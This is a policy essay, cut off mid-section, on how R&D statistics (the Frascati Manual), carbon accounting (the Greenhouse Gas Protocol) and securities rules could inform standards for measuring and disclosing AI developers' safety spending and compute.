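# What research and development statistics, carbon accounting and securities disclosure teach about standardizing AI safety disclosure

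## What a standard for AI safety disclosure would have to settle

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that they invest in safety. AI safety disclosure means reporting that investment, in figures or prose, to people outside the company. No common rule yet sets which activities a developer may count, what unit it should use or who should check the result, so two companies can publish honest figures that readers cannot compare.

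Governments, companies and investors have faced similar difficulties before. The Frascati Manual, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first issued in 1963, gives national statistical offices a common definition of research and development (R&D). The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which two non-profit organisations launched in 1998, gives companies rules for deciding which emissions are theirs and adding them up. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, wrote sustainability metrics for investors to use in each industry, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) later took over that work. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report cybersecurity incidents soon after judging them important to investors, and to describe annually how they manage cybersecurity risks.

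### Safety effort and the people who want it measured

Safety effort is the money, staff time and computing that a developer devotes to making AI systems less likely to cause harm. It measures input. A developer could spend heavily on methods that fail, or make more progress with an inexpensive idea than with a large budget.

Investors have an interest in the figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, after raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, gives its public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder might reasonably ask how much of the budget serves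 that purpose. Outside estimates do not help much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into R&D computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

A government that wanted to reserve a minimum share of computing power, or compute, for safety would first have to define safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company published measurements of its own work, including how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

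Researchers also need to know what share of compute goes to safety research, and at present they assume a figure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that splits its compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safer ones. Gan asks whether compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from research into stronger models. The scenario starts with safety research at 5 percent of compute, a figure that Gan assumes rather than takes from any company's accounts.

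The percentages in circulation refer to different quantities. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024, a group of researchers around Yoshua Bengio argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least one third of AI R&D budgets. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20 percent extra compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

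The last two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety work as Anthropic. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of one week's R&D compute, while OpenAI's 20 percent is compute added on top of other computing for a single kind of safety work. Anthropic also warned that its share is a poor guide to overall effort because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, a team of fifty people who read model outputs all day might add very little to a compute total.

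### Finke's count of publications

When companies don't publish comparable figures, outsiders can try to infer them from the companies' other publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke did this for three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts only in 2023.

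The method was simple enough for anyone to repeat. A program recorded the title and date of each item. Finke then gave only the titles to one of Google's Gemini models and asked how probable it was that each item concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety items changed over time.

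Anthropic's share fell, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. He concluded that this reputation rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank it level with OpenAI. He also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more. When he reposted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on the discussion site LessWrong, he added that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and that the exercise accurately measures something only dubiously connected to the real question.

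Readers there soon found problems. One pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment research website, which Finke's program had not visited. Claude compiled the reader's list of missing posts, which named fifteen, a large number compared with the 86 Finke had counted. Most are from 2025, so leaving them out lowers the end of Anthropic's curve more than the beginning and could explain part of the decline. Finke accepted the point, promised a second version and released the classifications so that others could check them.

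Finke thought the biggest fault in his count was that it treated every item as the same unit. A post on the front page of a company's website differs from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. He suggested counting preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors. A commenter added that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models and publishes it freely. That work adds to the total against which Finke measured its safety papers.

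A better program could not answer the objection that some research is never published. The same commenter wrote that developers seldom publish work that would help a rival build a stronger model, whereas many still publish safety work. Finke wondered whether successful results might surface after six months or so. The commenter did not think so, and said that a meaningful answer would need data from inside the companies.

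Selective publication can greatly distort estimates of how much of a developer's research is on safety. Suppose a developer completes 100 projects in a year, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 15 of the safety projects but only 10 of the other 80. Safety then makes up 60 percent of its publications but only 20 percent of its projects. If the developer completes the same mix of projects the next year and again publishes 15 on safety, but only 5 of the others, safety's share of publications rises to 75 percent although its share of projects hasn't changed. An outsider can therefore learn very little about safety's share of research from its share of publications, and changes in the published share may reflect publication policy as much as research.

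Other counts define safety research differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covered the same three companies from January 2022 to July 2024 and found 80 relevant papers. It included research that helps to develop systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, which leaves out smaller harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader category, "safety and reliability", added Meta, Microsoft and several universities, and found 1,178 such papers out of 9,439 on generative AI. Each count may be sound by its own definition, but none can be used to correct another.

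### Boundaries, adoption and assurance

A boundary rule determines whether an activity counts as safety work and whom it belongs to. The first question is hard to settle for joint work, which makes a model both safer and more capable or saleable. For example, training a model to reliably follow instructions reduces accidents and also pleases customers. A company could count all of that training as safety, none of it, or some fraction, and its headline figure would change greatly even if the work stayed the same.

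The right classification depends partly on what the figure is for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, so they classify as capabilities compute anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work, because companies will relabel their projects once a limit depends on the label. This approach is sensible for limiting capabilities growth, but it would understate safety effort, since much useful safety work has some commercial value.

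A standard would also have to settle whether routine work counts as safety work. Testing, monitoring and compliance can prevent harm even when they apply known methods and seek no new knowledge. In an example disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up, R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4 percent of compute, and classifiers that watch for misuse take another 4 percent. The company would therefore report 4 or 8 percent of its compute as safety work, depending on whether monitoring counts.

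A standard would also have to settle whose effort joint work is. A university team may run experiments on a developer's models, with a grant from the developer and one of the developer's employees as a co-author. If the developer and the university both report the project in full, anyone who adds up the reports counts it twice.

A boundary rule works only if companies follow it, and developers have reasons not to. Measurement takes staff time, and competitors can infer something about a developer's strategy from a breakdown of its compute. The first company to report also exposes itself to comparison with rivals that have disclosed nothing. Anthropic's 6 percent, for example, looks small mainly because other developers have published no equivalent figure. Anthropic released the figure voluntarily, along with its methods so that others could follow, while its chief executive was campaigning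 for a coordinated slowdown. Companies without such a campaign would need another motive, such as a law, a demand from investors or customers, or a tax advantage.

Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether people can rely on the reported information. Practitioners who check sustainability reports offer it at two levels of confidence. Assurance differs from transparency. For example, Finke's published code and classifications let readers catch errors in his sorting, but rerunning the code would not reveal an unpublished project.

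Compute leaves physical and digital traces, and a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan notes. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident about an AI developer's total compute but much less confident about how the company had divided it between the two, which is what the public wants to know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could then see the records, but they would still need a boundary rule separating safety from capability research to check the figures against, and at present the company would be supplying its own.

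### A statistic, a standard and a securities rule

The word "disclosure" covers arrangements with very different legal force.

| | Official statistic | Voluntary accounting standard | Securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations that a statistical office surveys | Any company that chooses to | Companies that offer or list securities on public markets |
| To whom | The statistical office, which publishes totals and keeps individual replies confidential | Anyone interested, including investors, customers and campaigners | The regulator and, through public filings, investors |
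| Under what penalty | Often a fine for failing to answer, where the law makes the survey compulsory | None in the standard itself, though a false claim can damage a reputation or breach other laws | Regulatory penalties and investor lawsuits, with prosecution possible for deliberate falsehood |
| Example | R&D surveys that follow the Frascati Manual | The Greenhouse Gas Protocol | The SEC's cybersecurity rules |

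A standard can move from one column to another. For example, a government can write a voluntary standard into law, after which breaking the same accounting rules carries a penalty.

Each arrangement has drawbacks when applied to AI developers. Confidentiality makes firms more willing to answer a statistical survey honestly, but it prevents anyone outside the statistical office from learning what a particular firm spends. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office might struggle to publish even a total without revealing individual companies' spending. A voluntary standard would produce figures for each company, but only for those that chose to report.

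A securities rule has the strongest penalties but reaches fewer developers, since one that stays private can avoid most of it. Filing with a regulator also doesn't amount to approval. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The system relies on the company's fear of the consequences if its statements prove false. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move towards that kind of liability. They would begin with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and go on to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

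### Material to whom?

No company can report everything, so disclosure regimes use a materiality test to decide what is important enough to include. Information is financially material if a company could reasonably expect it to influence investors' decisions. A data breach would pass that test if it threatened to drive away the company's largest customers, but might fail it if it hurt more people without affecting the company's prospects.

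Information has impact materiality if it concerns significant effects on people or the environment. Under this test, a company reports serious harm to outsiders even when it expects no loss to itself.

Anthropic's prospectus illustrates the gap between the two tests. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reports that the company devoted that many words, about 30 percent of the filing, to risk. The filing lists catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants the company to file a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. One example, which he says is missing from the prospectus, is workers losing skills by leaning on AI. He has a stake in the argument because he built the register of AI harms that he compares with the filing. He also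 expects some of these harms to affect shareholders eventually. The two tests would then converge, though perhaps too late for the people harmed first.

The choice of test could decide whether a company discloses its safety budget at all. Anthropic sells itself to investors partly on safety, so a sharp cut in its safety effort might well influence them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud provider. Alphabet could conclude that the same cut at DeepMind was too small to matter to its shareholders, and a purely financial test would then let it leave the cut undisclosed.

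## 1963 to 2015: how the Frascati Manual drew the line around research and development

Governments began to count research decades before they agreed on how to define it. In *What is Science?*, the historian Benoît Godin (2007) dates the official record from 1920, when the US National Research Council published a directory of about 300 industrial laboratories. The council listed any laboratory that did research "by a liberal interpretation". Twenty years later it still let each firm decide what to report, much as AI developers now decide what to call safety work. In the early 1950s Robert Anthony, an accountant at Harvard Business School, estimated that differences in bookkeeping alone could change a figure for industrial research by up to 20 percent.

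### The meeting at Frascati

Most OECD members began to survey their R&D around 1960, when national spending on it was growing fast. *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work to Create New Knowledge* (Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024) traces the urgency to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, citing Chris Freeman, the economist who drafted the manual. The national surveys differed in scope and method, so a minister could not compare two reports to find out whether France spent more on research than Britain.

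*The Making of statistical standards* (Godin, 2008) says governments hoped that figures would help them decide how much to give to science, how to balance priorities, and how efficient research was. *The culture of numbers* (Godin, 2010) recounts that budget officials in the United States thought research spending was growing too fast and wanted to control it. But officials elsewhere in government used the same statistics as targets to persuade institutions to spend more.

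According to the history annexed to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the OECD appointed Freeman as a consultant, and member governments commented on his draft of the standard in the autumn of 1962. In June 1963 their experts met at a villa in Frascati, near Rome, and revised and accepted the text. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 1963* (1963) was formally titled *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, but people soon named it after the town.

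The first edition was about 60 pages long. In it, Freeman and the experts told statisticians to add up all the activity of research organisations, subtract whatever was not research, and then add the research done elsewhere by factories, universities and others. The total depended on what statisticians subtracted, but the manual gave no general definition of research. It defined three types of research and distinguished all of them from routine work by whether the activity contained "an element of novelty or innovation".

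Freeman also worked on a seven-country comparison based on figures from before the standard. It concluded that the available statistics were far from adequate. Seventeen countries then reported data for 1963 or 1964 under the new rules, many after running special surveys for the first time.

The second edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 1970* (1970), introduced a general definition of R&D and brought the guidance closer to other international statistical standards. It defined R&D as creative work done "on a systematic basis" to increase scientific and technical knowledge and put it to new uses. The 1976 edition added the social sciences and humanities. The 1981 edition made few substantive changes, though a later supplement dealt with universities, where the same people teach and do research. The 1994 edition gave more attention to software and the internationalisation of research, and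 the 2002 edition gave more to services. By 2015 the manual had grown to 402 pages.

The core definition changed little after 1970, apart from its extension beyond science and technology, but the list of exclusions grew much more. As Godin shows, the first edition excluded four kinds of related scientific activity, such as general data collection and the training of scientists. The 1970 edition listed seven, and later editions added policy studies and routine software development. When new kinds of work appeared near the boundary, the experts usually added a ruling rather than changing the definition.

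### What the definition requires

The OECD now defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and "to devise new applications of available knowledge". Knowledge of people, cultures and societies counts, as well as natural science.

The key words in the definition are "in order to", which make purpose part of the test. A chemist who sets out to find a new catalyst has done R&D even if the search fails, but a plant operator who notices something interesting during an ordinary shift has not.

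There are three types of R&D. Basic research seeks new knowledge of what underlies phenomena, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more, to create new products or processes or improve old ones. For example, a chemist who studies a class of polymer-forming reactions is doing basic research. Adjusting one of those reactions to yield a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research, and scaling the improved process up from the laboratory is experimental development.

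Experimental development is much narrower than product development, which runs from the first idea to the sale. A carmaker does experimental development while it tests whether an unfamiliar technology will work in a new model. Once it knows, most of the remaining work on the car falls outside R&D, however expensive that work is.

The 2015 edition brought together five criteria that were scattered through earlier editions. To count as R&D, an activity must meet all five, at least in principle. It must be novel, which for a business means that the findings are new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Taking apart a competitor's product to learn how it works doesn't count, but a project to reproduce an earlier result can if it turns up discrepancies. The work must also be creative, with at least one researcher contributing the ideas. Processing data is not R&D, but a project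 to develop new methods of processing it could be.

For work to count as R&D, its outcome must be uncertain, or at least the time and money needed to reach it. In the OECD's example, an engineer who builds a prototype to test a technical concept that may well fail is doing R&D, but one who builds a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate is not.

Systematic work has a plan, a budget and records of what people did and found. A small firm without a laboratory can qualify by assigning a few employees, including a researcher, to solve a practical problem. The results must also be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use them. A company may keep them secret if it records them for its own researchers. Negative results also meet this requirement, so a firm may still count a project that shows it cannot develop a product as intended.

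The same activity can often count as R&D or not, depending on its purpose. A routine autopsy to establish the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Watching the pathologist might not be enough to tell them apart, so a statistician has to know why the hospital ordered the work, and usually only the hospital can say.

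### Eleven borderline activities

These criteria are general and leave companies a lot of room for interpretation when they fill in a survey. The OECD therefore also specifies how to classify eleven activities that businesses commonly carry out alongside R&D.

| Activity | Ruling | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | In | While the main aim is still to improve the design |
| Pilot plant | In | While its main purpose is R&D |
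| Industrial design | Split | Design that R&D requires counts; design for the production process does not |
| Industrial engineering and tooling up | Split | Counts as "feedback" R&D or within an innovation process; does not count for ordinary production |
| Trial production | Split | Counts if it involves full-scale testing followed by further design and engineering |
| Pre-production development | Out | No exception listed |
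| After-sales service and troubleshooting | Out | Except where a problem requires new R&D |
| Patent and licence work | Out | Except patent work directly connected with an R&D project |
| Routine tests | Out | Even if R&D staff do them |
| Data collection | Out | Except as an integral part of R&D |
| Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations | Out | No exception listed |

Most of the conditions mark the point at which an activity stops being R&D. A company developing a pump for corrosive liquids may need several prototypes to test with different chemicals, and all of them count as R&D. The R&D ends once the design has passed its tests. If the company then builds a few more pumps to meet a temporary need, their cost does not count, even if the same research team builds them.

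The OECD counts only part of trial production as R&D. Adjusting automatic welding equipment to run as fast as possible is not R&D. But if the first production run exposes a fault that only further research can fix, the OECD counts that research as "feedback" R&D. The same exception applies to after-sales service.

Defence projects are harder to divide into R&D and other work. After a new fighter-bomber's first flight tests, an air force may order up to ten more airframes to integrate the aircraft into a wider defence system. Some of that work is new and some is not, and the OECD concedes that separating the two takes "engineering judgement". The sums can be very large, so two honest engineers who judge the same project differently could produce noticeably different national R&D totals.

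The Manual excludes routine tests because they do not produce the kind of new knowledge its definition requires. A laboratory is not doing R&D when it checks products against a standard, but it is when its staff devise a substantially better test. Similarly, collecting readings from a detector in a particle physics experiment counts as R&D, but conducting a quarterly unemployment survey does not, even if researchers later use the data.

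Routine inspections of food and medicines also fall outside R&D, no matter how much harm they prevent. A safety figure that used the Frascati boundary would have the same exclusion.

### Three devices for mixed cases

Some costs serve both research and another purpose. The Frascati Manual handles many of them with the primary-objective test, which classifies mixed work by its main aim. A pilot plant counts as R&D while its main purpose is to provide experience and engineering data. The company may sell what the plant produces, and it doesn't subtract the receipts from its R&D spending. Once the plant switches to normal commercial production, it no longer counts as R&D, even if people still call it a pilot plant.

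The test is simple, but it counts either all of an activity's spending or none of it. Suppose a pilot plant costs $10 million a year and its managers attribute 60 percent of its purpose to experiments. The company reports the full $10 million. If that share later falls to 40 percent, it reports nothing, although much research continues. A company that wants a high or low figure has a reason to describe the plant's main purpose accordingly.

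For very costly plants and prototypes, the OECD counts as R&D only the additional cost that arises from their experimental nature. Its examples are the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers. Builders may construct these almost entirely from existing materials and technology, and the icebreaker will serve paying customers while engineers learn from it. If the new icebreaker costs $230 million and a conventional one would have cost $200 million, R&D spending is $30 million. Under the primary-objective test, it would be either $230 million or zero. The additional-cost rule seems fairer here, but it requires someone to estimate what a conventional ship would have cost.

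The Frascati Manual has a separate rule for clinical trials. Drug companies test a new medicine on volunteers in three phases before regulators permit its manufacture, and sometimes in a fourth phase afterwards. Phases 1 to 3 can count as R&D, but phase 4 counts only if it brings about a further scientific or technological advance. Work before approval doesn't automatically count, because a company waiting for permission after phase 3 may already be preparing its marketing.

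The three rules have different justifications. The primary-objective test follows from the definition of R&D, which already depends on purpose. Assigning the whole cost to the main purpose is a choice, though, and statisticians could just as logically divide it proportionally among the purposes. The additional-cost rule also follows from the definition, because the conventional part of an icebreaker adds nothing to knowledge. The clinical-trial rule is largely an agreement. The OECD says that phases 1 to 3 count "by convention", for international comparison. Approval is also a practical cutoff because companies can look up its date. The condition on phase 4 relies on the definition again, so it has the same difficulties.

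Other rules depend on what survey respondents can answer. The experts leave out geological research that a mining company does as a subsidiary part of its prospecting. They would count it in theory, but they found it difficult to write a precise definition that companies would understand. Cleaners and security guards who support a laboratory don't count as R&D personnel, but a share of their cost counts as overhead in R&D spending, so by agreement a country's staff and spending figures have slightly different boundaries.

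The OECD also recommends collecting figures from whoever performs the research and asking them where the money came from. If a university uses a company's grant to study corrosion, the university reports the spending and names business as the source. The company does not report it as its own research, and raising or distributing grants does not count as R&D. Funders can supply a second set of figures, but the two sets rarely match exactly, so statisticians should not mix them.

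### How the manual spread

The manual was written by national experts on R&D statistics who would have to use it themselves. They negotiated each edition and agreed on it by consensus, drawing on surveys they had run in their own countries. They had little reason to adopt a rule that their own respondents couldn't follow. UNESCO, the European Union and regional bodies helped spread the standard beyond the OECD's members.

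The manual has never been binding, but national laws in many countries made business surveys compulsory and kept the replies confidential. The main statistic is gross domestic expenditure on R&D, the total that businesses, governments, universities and private non-profit organisations spend on R&D within the country. Governments rank themselves and set targets using the ratio of this total to gross domestic product (GDP).

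National accountants adopted the definition next. They had treated R&D as an expense used up in production. The 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for measuring economies, reclassified it as an investment that builds a lasting asset, which changed how countries calculate GDP. During the revision, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2008) recorded strong support among countries but also considerable concern that the change was premature. It suggested that countries first work out the technical difficulties in satellite accounts, which are separate tables that do not alter the main figures.

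Legislators also borrowed the definition, sometimes with changes, to decide which companies deserved tax relief or other support. The experts had written it for surveys, whose respondents gain nothing by stretching it, but a company seeking tax relief can gain a lot. When the experts prepared the 2015 edition, they had to keep the core wording as stable as possible, partly because so many laws referred to it. They also received repeated requests for clarification, many of which they attributed to "conflicting agendas and vested interests".

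The R&D expense in a company's annual report follows financial accounting rules instead of the Frascati Manual, and the OECD warns that it is generally not comparable with Frascati data. The standard therefore succeeded with governments but did not give investors a common measure of what each company spends on R&D.

### Did the statisticians create what they measured?

Godin argues that they did. Officials could have defined science in other ways, and some did. Soviet statistics on "science" included training, design and museums, and UNESCO wanted to count supporting services such as scientific information. Freeman acknowledged in the manual's first edition that in some countries these activities might take more people and money than R&D. The OECD discussed extending the manual to them but soon dropped the idea. UNESCO kept trying, but few countries were interested, and it lost much of its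 capacity for the work after the United States left in 1984.

Godin attributes the exclusion mainly to officials' view that research was more prestigious than the routine tasks around it. He also records practical reasons, including the difficulty of separating the supporting activities in government budgets. Prestige alone seems a weak explanation for a boundary that includes scaling up a chemical process but leaves out training scientists.

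Much of what counts as R&D is not research in the everyday sense. Early surveys by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) classified 68.3 percent of national R&D spending as development and only 9.1 percent as basic research. Some economists objected that development was adjustment rather than invention, and David Novick of the RAND Corporation urged people to treat research and development separately. Development was still counted with research, partly because it made up such a large share of industrial and military work.

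Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology…*, shows that Anthony and the NSF devised the three types for statistical purposes, and that people later came to think of them as a sequence from basic research through applied research to development. In 2015 the OECD still needed to warn that the order of the types does not imply such a sequence, which is decent evidence for Godin's point.

Godin's most concrete complaint concerns the word "systematic". It once could mean that a researcher followed scientific method, but in surveys it came to mean that a company had an organised laboratory. This was partly because large laboratories kept separate accounts and were cheaper to survey than thousands of small firms. Small firms often do research without a separate department or budget. In the 1980s the economist Alfred Kleinknecht ran his own survey and found four times as much research labour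 in small and medium-sized firms as the government's survey had. He concluded that the official survey might be missing as much as a third of all industrial R&D. As Godin says, governments may also neglect to support the firms their surveys miss.

The usual reply is that a stable convention is useful even if it is partly arbitrary. A survey that captures only two-thirds of a country's research every year will still measure its growth rate correctly. It will also rank two countries correctly if it misses the same share of research in both. Users of the statistics made a similar case during the 2015 revision, when they asked the experts to preserve the historical series.

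This is a good defence of trends in national totals if the missing share stays roughly constant. It fails if research moves towards small firms or services, where surveys miss more of it. National offices have since found errors of that kind in their own figures. Stability also doesn't help much when a government uses the definition to decide which firms receive money, because a consistent omission then hurts the same firms every year.

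A written convention also lets researchers estimate what a survey has missed. Kleinknecht could do this for the official survey because it had a definition and a method that he could compare with his own. Nobody could have done it for the 1920 directory, in which each laboratory decided for itself what counted as research. When the OECD's experts next revised the manual, they considered removing "systematic" from the definition but kept it because it helped to exclude other activities. They also rejected a proposal to narrow the definition to "permanent and organised" work.

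## 1998 to 2026: how the Greenhouse Gas Protocol assigns emissions to companies

The OECD's experts spent decades deciding which work counts as research. Carbon accountants have less trouble deciding what to count, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whatever its emitter intended. Their main difficulty is deciding which company to assign it to. A coal-fired power station may have several shareholders, a separate operator and thousands of customers, and people could reasonably hold any of them responsible for its emissions. Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About*, writes that executives who have been talking openly can become guarded or go quiet when he brings up carbon accounting.

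### Who wrote the standard

The World Resources Institute (WRI) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) launched the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol in 1998. WRI is an American environmental non-profit, and WBCSD is a coalition of large companies based in Geneva. Industrial countries had agreed on emissions targets at Kyoto the year before, and governments were considering carbon taxes and emissions trading. Companies expected to need emissions figures for whatever policies followed, and they stood to save money if one set of figures satisfied everyone who asked. Outsiders wanted figures they could compare between companies and over time.

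The partners published a first edition in September 2001. After two years of consultation, they published a second, the GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2004), which companies still use. The group that revised it included BP, Shell, Ford and the cement maker Holcim, as well as the World Wildlife Fund, government environment agencies and accounting firms. BP, Shell and Ford also helped pay for the work, along with charitable foundations and two US government agencies.

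Oil companies helped write and fund the rules for measuring their own emissions, an arrangement a regulator might hesitate to allow. The drafters learned from it what data companies held, much as the statisticians who wrote the Frascati Manual knew what their survey respondents could answer. The arrangement probably also helps explain why the standard leaves companies so many choices.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's five principles are relevance, completeness, consistency, transparency and accuracy, and they come partly from financial accounting. The completeness principle rules out a size threshold below which companies could ignore a source, though many would like one. A threshold would save little work, because a company can show that a source falls below it only by measuring the source. A company may still leave a source out if it discloses and explains the omission.

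### Dividing a joint venture

Companies often share ownership of factories, pipelines and power stations. Before a company adds up its emissions, it sets an organisational boundary, which determines the operations it treats as its own. The GHG Protocol offers three approaches. Under equity share, a company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest, normally its percentage of ownership. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions from any operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies, and none from other operations. Under financial control, the test is whether the company can direct the operation's policies in order to profit from it.

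Suppose a joint venture emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Firm A owns 40 percent and operates the plant, while firm B owns 60 percent. The equity share approach assigns 40,000 tonnes to A and 60,000 to B. The operational control approach assigns all 100,000 tonnes to A. If B's majority stake gives it financial control, the financial control approach assigns all 100,000 tonnes to B.

Each approach accounts for every tonne once, provided that both firms use the same one. The standard lets each firm choose separately.

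| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | A reports | B reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Equity share | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | Operational control | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Operational control | Equity share | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Equity share | Operational control | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

In the last row, 60,000 tonnes appear in neither company's report, although both companies followed the rules. Each company also has a reason to prefer the approach that gives it the smaller figure.

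When the second edition appeared, BP reported its emissions by equity share, in line with its financial accounts, while Shell reported by operational control, in line with its safety and environmental policies. The standard also includes an example of an invented chemicals group called Holland Industries. The group owns 56 percent of one venture but doesn't control it, so it counts 56 percent of that venture's emissions by equity share and none under either form of control. It owns a third of another venture and operates it, so it counts a third of that venture's emissions by equity share and all of them by operational control.

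Governments usually prefer operational control because the operator must comply with the law. It also suits judging managers, who can't do much about a plant that someone else runs. Equity share gives investors a better picture of a company's financial exposure, but a part-owner may struggle to get data from a plant it doesn't operate. The first edition encouraged companies to report both ways. The second still encourages them to calculate both but accepts a single figure, which saves companies work but makes their emissions harder to compare. According to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), organisational boundaries are among the first topics its experts are reconsidering. Two AI developers with a joint safety laboratory would also have to choose whether to divide its budget by control or by equity share.

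### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

The company next sorts its emissions into three classes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources it owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, including the production of materials it buys, its employees' flights and its customers' use of its products.

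Scope 3 is often the largest of the three scopes. DHL Express Nordic, a delivery company, hired other firms to carry most of its goods. In Sweden, its emissions were 7,265 tonnes in Scope 1, 52 in Scope 2 and 327,634 in Scope 3. A report limited to the first two scopes would have left out 98 percent of the total. IKEA found that customers' journeys to its stores made up 66 percent of its emissions inventory, which is directly relevant to where it builds stores.

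IKEA estimated that figure by asking customers at selected stores how far they had travelled and how many people were in the car, then extrapolating to every store. The estimate is good enough to show that customer travel matters, but probably too rough to rank IKEA against another retailer. The 2004 edition requires any company that claims to follow the standard to report Scopes 1 and 2, and leaves Scope 3 optional. It also warns that Scope 3 figures may not suit comparisons, since companies choose which activities to include. A separate Scope 3 standard, published in 2011, has fifteen categories and requires companies that adopt it to justify anything they leave out.

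The scopes allow several companies to report the same tonne. In one of the standard's examples, a generator produces 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and emits 20 tonnes. A utility buys the electricity through a trader, loses 5 MWh in its wires and sells 95 MWh to a factory. The generator reports 20 tonnes in Scope 1. In Scope 2, the utility reports 1 tonne for the electricity it lost, and the factory reports 19 tonnes for the electricity it bought. In Scope 3, the utility reports 19 tonnes for the electricity it sold, and the factory may report 1 tonne for the electricity lost in the utility's wires. The trader may report all 20 tonnes as additional information outside the scopes.

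The 20 tonnes therefore appear once in each of the three scopes. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies cannot both claim the same tonne within the same scope, as long as they set their organisational boundaries the same way. It allows repetition across scopes because more than one company can reduce the same emissions. For example, the generator could change fuel, and the factory could use less power.

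As a result, nobody can add up companies' totals to find out how much a country emits. Governments don't need to, because they calculate national emissions from economic data. However, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol says that emissions trading schemes have to prevent double counting, because two companies must not sell the same reduction. The Frascati Manual avoids double counting by having only the organisation that performs the research report it, which suits a statistic whose main purpose is a national total.

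### Comparing a company with its past

To show progress, a company needs a base year, an earlier year with reliable data that it can compare later years against. The comparison is misleading if the company has since bought or sold part of its business. Selling a steelworks, for example, would cut the company's reported emissions without changing how much enters the atmosphere.

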